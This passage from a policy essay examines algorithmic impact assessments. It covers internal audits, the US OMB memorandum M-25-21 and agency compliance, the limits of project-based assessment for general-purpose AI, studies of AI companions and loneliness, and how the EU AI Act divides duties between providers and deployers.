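Moss and colleagues expect internal audits to supply much of any serious algorithmic impact assessment, and find it hard to imagine a company completing an assessment without a process like the one Raji and colleagues designed. Technology companies often know little about the models they have released, including whom the training data represents. Internal auditors can learn such things before launch, and can ask engineers why they designed a model as they did. Developers have responded to critical audits published by outsiders with design details that those auditors had no way to obtain.

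Moss and colleagues conclude that even a thorough internal audit is not accountability, because nobody has a formal duty to answer to the people affected. This is compatible with the argument for SMACTR, because Raji and colleagues ask who can find a problem early enough to prevent it, while Moss and colleagues ask who can make the company fix it.

A law could make the audit compulsory, but companies would still interpret what it required. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst explains that regulators must leave the developer some discretion because they rely on knowledge that only the developer has. He expects companies to use it according to their usual priorities, such as profit and avoiding liability. A duty to think early about social effects can then become a compliance routine. Data & Society calls a similar danger "legal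 endogeneity": a regulator lets companies choose how to demonstrate compliance and ends up accepting their idea of a good assessment.

Selbst nevertheless supports such duties, because even half-hearted assessments leave documents from which policymakers can learn how companies build these systems. In earlier work, which Moss and colleagues cite, Selbst also argued that a duty to assess gives an organisation a reason to learn what its systems do and whom they affect. Policymakers can learn from the documents only if someone outside the company sees them.

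### A binding duty in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget supervises US federal agencies on the president's behalf. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires them to complete an "AI impact assessment" before deploying high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, civil rights, health, or access to housing or jobs. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet this and other minimum requirements for each high-impact system or stop using it.

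The memorandum does well on several of the ten components. It has a legal basis in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and a clear time frame, requiring an assessment before use and periodic updates. Its method includes a comparison with existing agency processes and an account of the effects of "using or not using AI", which resembles SIA's description of the future without the project. The agency must also describe its data, costs and planned mitigation. However, the listed impacts centre on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and omit the cohesion and culture of communities.

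The agency performs most of the remaining roles itself. It writes the assessment and decides whether a use is high-impact, and it can rebut the presumption that listed uses, such as hiring and predicting crime, are high-impact. The independent reviewer works for the same agency, though not on the system, and passes any concerns to the official who accepts the risk, who can sign despite them. Agencies must publish inventories of their AI and summaries of waivers, but need not publish the assessments. They must offer the public a way to give feedback "where appropriate", and OMB recommends public hearings but does not require them.

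OMB comes closest to being a forum because it can demand reports from agencies. It is outside each agency but within the same executive branch, and the same memorandum directs agencies to speed up their use of AI. People affected by a decision should be able to get human review and an appeal when appropriate. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so affected people cannot rely on it alone to challenge a missing assessment.

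The duty covers a growing number of AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the total at 3,611 in 56 agencies, about twice the 2024 figure. Agencies had some practice, because an earlier memorandum contained similar requirements. According to *AI in Action*, a summary on the federal Chief Information Officers Council's website, by December 2024 they had assessed more than 80 per cent of the uses that could affect rights or safety.

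After the 2026 deadline, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. In *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, it reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update. The results show that the duty changed some agencies' behaviour, although a completed entry does not show that the assessment was good.

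Agencies could also avoid the duty by reclassifying a use as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two uses, including Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Some of these changes may have been correct. When Homeland Security later updated its inventory, FedScoop found that the department's border agency had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had erased the risk-management entries it had already completed.

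Whether a hiring tool must be assessed depends on how the rules define the systems they cover. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that tools which support the evaluation of applicants probably do not qualify, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Canada's Department of National Defence had used similar reasoning, saying that its own hiring tool did not make the final decision. In both countries, an applicant could miss out on a job because of a low ranking from a tool that had not been assessed.

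Homeland Security has the most contentious uses of AI. Before the deadline, FedScoop reported that immigration officers were already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, although the agency had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. The department's new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy. For high-impact AI, that policy requires a written justification, a report to OMB within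 30 days and a public summary, so how much it limits waivers depends on whether OMB enforces it.

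## Whether project-based assessment suits general-purpose AI

SMACTR, Canada's tool and the US memorandum all tie an assessment to a particular system and what an organisation does with it, much as SIA ties one to a pipeline or a mine. This approach suits general-purpose AI poorly because one model can write code, draft legal documents and tell children stories, and its provider, the company that develops and supplies it, does not choose among these tasks. Deployers, the organisations that put the model to a particular use, and millions of individuals make that choice.

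### What project assessment presupposes

A project assessment starts from a description of the intervention. Berger's inquiry could count river crossings because the companies had drawn a route. A general-purpose model has no comparable description of its use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the way developers build it. Developers of a system that predicts loan defaults train it on past loans with known outcomes, so the task exists before the system does. Developers of a language model train it mainly to fill in missing words, and the result turns out to be useful for many other things. Deployers then steer it with instructions or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). The provider may also update the model after release, so even an accurate description can go out of date.

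An assessment also needs to identify the people affected. Berger could visit 35 communities along the route, but a model's provider knows its customers and little about the people those customers make decisions about. Records of use help only in part. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that practical guidance accounted for 28.8 per cent of use, information seeking for 24.4 per cent and writing for 23.9 per cent, according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Such figures show what people ask for, but not who receives a letter written with ChatGPT or what happens afterwards.

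The baseline is a problem because people were already using earlier models when the latest one came out, so a survey conducted just before a release would describe a society that AI had already begun to change.

Not going ahead is also a weaker alternative for a general-purpose model than for a dam. If a government refuses a dam, the valley isn't flooded, but if a company withholds a model, its customers may just use a rival's similar one. Withholding has more effect when the model can do something that no other model can.

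The last requirement is a decision that the findings can still change. A model can compare well with a dam here, because a provider that runs it on its own servers can restrict, retrain or withdraw it years after release. If the provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can keep copies, and the decision to release it is much harder to reverse.

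### A benefits office

These difficulties are smaller when an assessor looks at one use of a general-purpose model. Suppose a government department wants a model to summarise benefit applications for caseworkers, who will read the summaries before they decide. The department can describe this intervention and identify the applicants. Its records provide a baseline, including processing times, refusals and successful appeals. It has not yet signed a contract, so it can still compare the model with simpler software or with giving caseworkers more time.

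The assessor might take 1,000 closed applications and ask experienced staff to compare each summary with the full file. Suppose 20 summaries leave out evidence that supports the claim, and 12 of the 20 concern people with several short-term jobs. At that rate, 50,000 applications a year would produce about 1,000 defective summaries, 600 of them for that group. The department could then require caseworkers to open the full file before refusing anyone. Giving some caseworkers only the summaries and others the full files in a further trial would show whether the omissions change decisions. Interviews with applicants might reveal a different effect, such as a reluctance to disclose an illness to a computer.

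Six months later the provider replaces the model. The new one writes shorter summaries, and the share with missing evidence rises from 2 to 3 per cent, or 500 more cases a year. The department's assessment still describes the old model. A contract could require the provider to give advance notice of updates and keep the old version available while staff repeat the test on the same 1,000 files. But the provider would have to agree, and the repeated test would detect only the kinds of error the department had thought to look for.

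Project-based assessment would miss effects that build up across organisations. A bank and a housing association might use the same model to summarise applications, and it might leave out the same kind of evidence for both. Each could reasonably consider its own error rate tolerable. A person with irregular work who applied to both would face the combined effect, but neither organisation's assessment would record it.

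### Effects across many users

Some cumulative effects arise without a deployer like the benefits office, because people use the model by themselves. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, run by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Век's Russian newspaper report, *Исследование* (2026), gives the sample as 15,925. A third had used AI as a companion, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 82 per cent had used it to look things up. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

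This link is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish an impact. The survey compares users with non-users, so it cannot show how the users would have fared without AI companions. The whole gap could arise because lonely people are more likely to start using them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely before any of them has an AI companion. Half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the other 800 then start using one. If nobody's loneliness changes, 100 of the 300 users will be lonely (33 per cent), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14 per cent).

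The researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects users' social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. Isolation from adults, for example, might lead to both loneliness and the use of an AI companion. Young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship in the survey. The survey also asked about AI companions in general, so even if it had shown that they cause loneliness, it would not have shown which company's product was responsible.

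Random assignment deals with much of this problem. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, so prior loneliness should not differ systematically between the groups. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely than the one-day group, with an estimated effect of −0.10 (p = 0.03). Its members also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

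Because 84.4 per cent of the participants said they used AI most often for productivity, an assessor who looked for social effects only in companion products would have missed this result. Similarly, a benefits office would probably study its applicants and not check whether caseworkers had stopped consulting one another.

The experiment is a limited measure of AI's effects on society. Participants knew they were giving up AI, which could have influenced how they rated their loneliness or led them to plan more social activities. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after participants resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02), so the break may have changed their habits in ways that don't simply reverse the effect of using AI. The trial also removed AI from individuals while the people around them kept it, so it can't show what happens when a whole school or workplace adopts a model.

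### Whether to assess the use or the model

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should normally assess uses of a model, because harm depends on context. A model raises concerns about discrimination when an employer uses it to screen applicants, confidentiality when a lawyer uses it to draft documents, and security when a programmer uses it to write code. Rules for the model itself have to ignore these details, so they tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

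Wang and colleagues also argue that general-purpose models are harder to test. An evaluator of a loan-default predictor knows what it should predict and which data it will receive, and another evaluator can repeat the test. Tests of general models often use multiple-choice questions on reasoning or language that bear little resemblance to people's work, and the same model can behave very differently after fine-tuning. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that a developer cannot judge this reliably without knowing how people will use the model and what safeguards will be in place.

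They also distrust technical proxies for danger, such as the amount of computation used in training. A threshold can miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train and include a harmless climate model. Such proxies also invite evasion. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so some seed producers instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which the rules did not cover.

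However, only the provider can see or change the model. The benefits office cannot inspect the training data, correct a bias at its source or stop an update. If a defect in the model affects ten thousand deployers, it makes little sense for each of them to look for it separately, and many small ones never will. Some dangers also exist whatever responsible deployers do. If the same model can guide somebody through making a biological weapon, the benefits office's safeguards will not prevent that, and the person would ignore any requirement to complete an assessment.

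Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if rules on uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They also reject any general exemption for providers, because providers are few, powerful and still in control of the systems they release. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a test of the model can predict, which is a good deal for weapons knowledge but much less for whether a tired caseworker will trust a bad summary.

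A third position gives duties to both providers and deployers and makes them share what they learn. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish unfairness at the level of the model, the system and society. At the model level, speech recognition performs worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. At the system level, a court may rely on the transcripts, and the errors can affect a judgment. Many such decisions can widen inequality across society. Raman and colleagues want providers to study how their design choices affect fairness and to disclose whom they supply. They want deployers, who are closer to the people affected, to disclose information about users and evaluate the system where it operates.

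In the benefits example, the provider would warn the department about known weaknesses and coming updates. The department would report the missing evidence about short-term jobs, and the provider could correct the model or alert the bank. This is better than each party assessing alone, but it depends on someone acting on the reports. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. Responsibility can also be hard to establish afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the model and that a court cannot easily separate the provider's contribution from the deployer's.

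### How the EU AI Act divides the task

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places duties at both levels. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for uses in critical infrastructure, as well as deployers of some credit and insurance systems. As the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, the deployer must describe:

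- the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
- the groups of people whom the use is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them
- the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to a national market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require the authority's approval before deployment. It also does not require a baseline or a comparison with not using the system. The deployer must update the assessment if it considers that one of the listed elements has changed, but it could fail to notice that a model update has changed the risks.

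The benefits office might not have to do the assessment at all. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists certain uses that control access to essential public services as high-risk. Systems that only prepare material for a human assessment can be exempt. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications, which call for a narrow reading of the exemptions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that a system does not qualify if it profiles people or produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. A tool that marked applicants as "probably ineligible" would therefore need an assessment, while one that only shortened their files has a better claim to the exemption. Canada's directive covers both kinds of tool, and the shortened files could affect the decision just as much by leaving something out.

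Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including documenting their models for companies that build on them. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must allocate within the company under the code: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Raman and colleagues criticise the code for concentrating on serious incidents and malfunctions and giving too little attention to the aggregate effects of biased outputs.

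The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, and fines for those providers |
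| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment of personal data use is unlikely to contain much about community life. In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for Article 27. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027, so there is still time to add questions about model updates.

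Young people's use of AI companions is largely outside both sets of duties. A company that offers a companion app does not normally provide a public service, and the Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but a gradual decline in time spent with friends, across millions of users and several providers, might involve neither.

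### Plans and wider social change

SIA practitioners can answer the charge that their method suits only single projects by pointing to Vanclay's definition, which also covers policies, programmes and wider social change. On this view, it is a mistake to copy only the part of SIA that deals with permits.

Strategic assessment is a working precedent, since it examines a whole plan before an authority approves the projects within it. EU Directive 2001/42/EC requires public authorities to assess the environmental effects of many plans and programmes, in fields such as transport, energy and land use, before adopting them. The authority must consider reasonable alternatives, describe how the environment would probably develop without the plan, take cumulative effects into account, consult the public and monitor significant effects afterwards. The early timing is useful because an assessor of a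 national transport plan can still compare roads with railways, while usually only the route is left to compare by the time a single motorway is assessed.

A government could do the same before introducing AI assistants across all its departments. It could survey applicants and staff in advance, introduce the assistants in some offices first, and compare those offices with the rest. The assessment could cover the effects on people who deal with several departments, and the government would have more bargaining power over model updates than a single benefits office. Each department would still need to examine its own use of the assistants, but it could start from the shared findings.

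The precedent has two weaknesses. In practice, SIA assessors have seldom examined cumulative impact, and strategic assessment needs an authority with a plan to adopt. No authority planned for a third of young people to use AI as a companion. The closest equivalent to a proponent is each company that decides to offer an AI companion, and the closest equivalent to a plan is a government's policy on who may use them and from what age.
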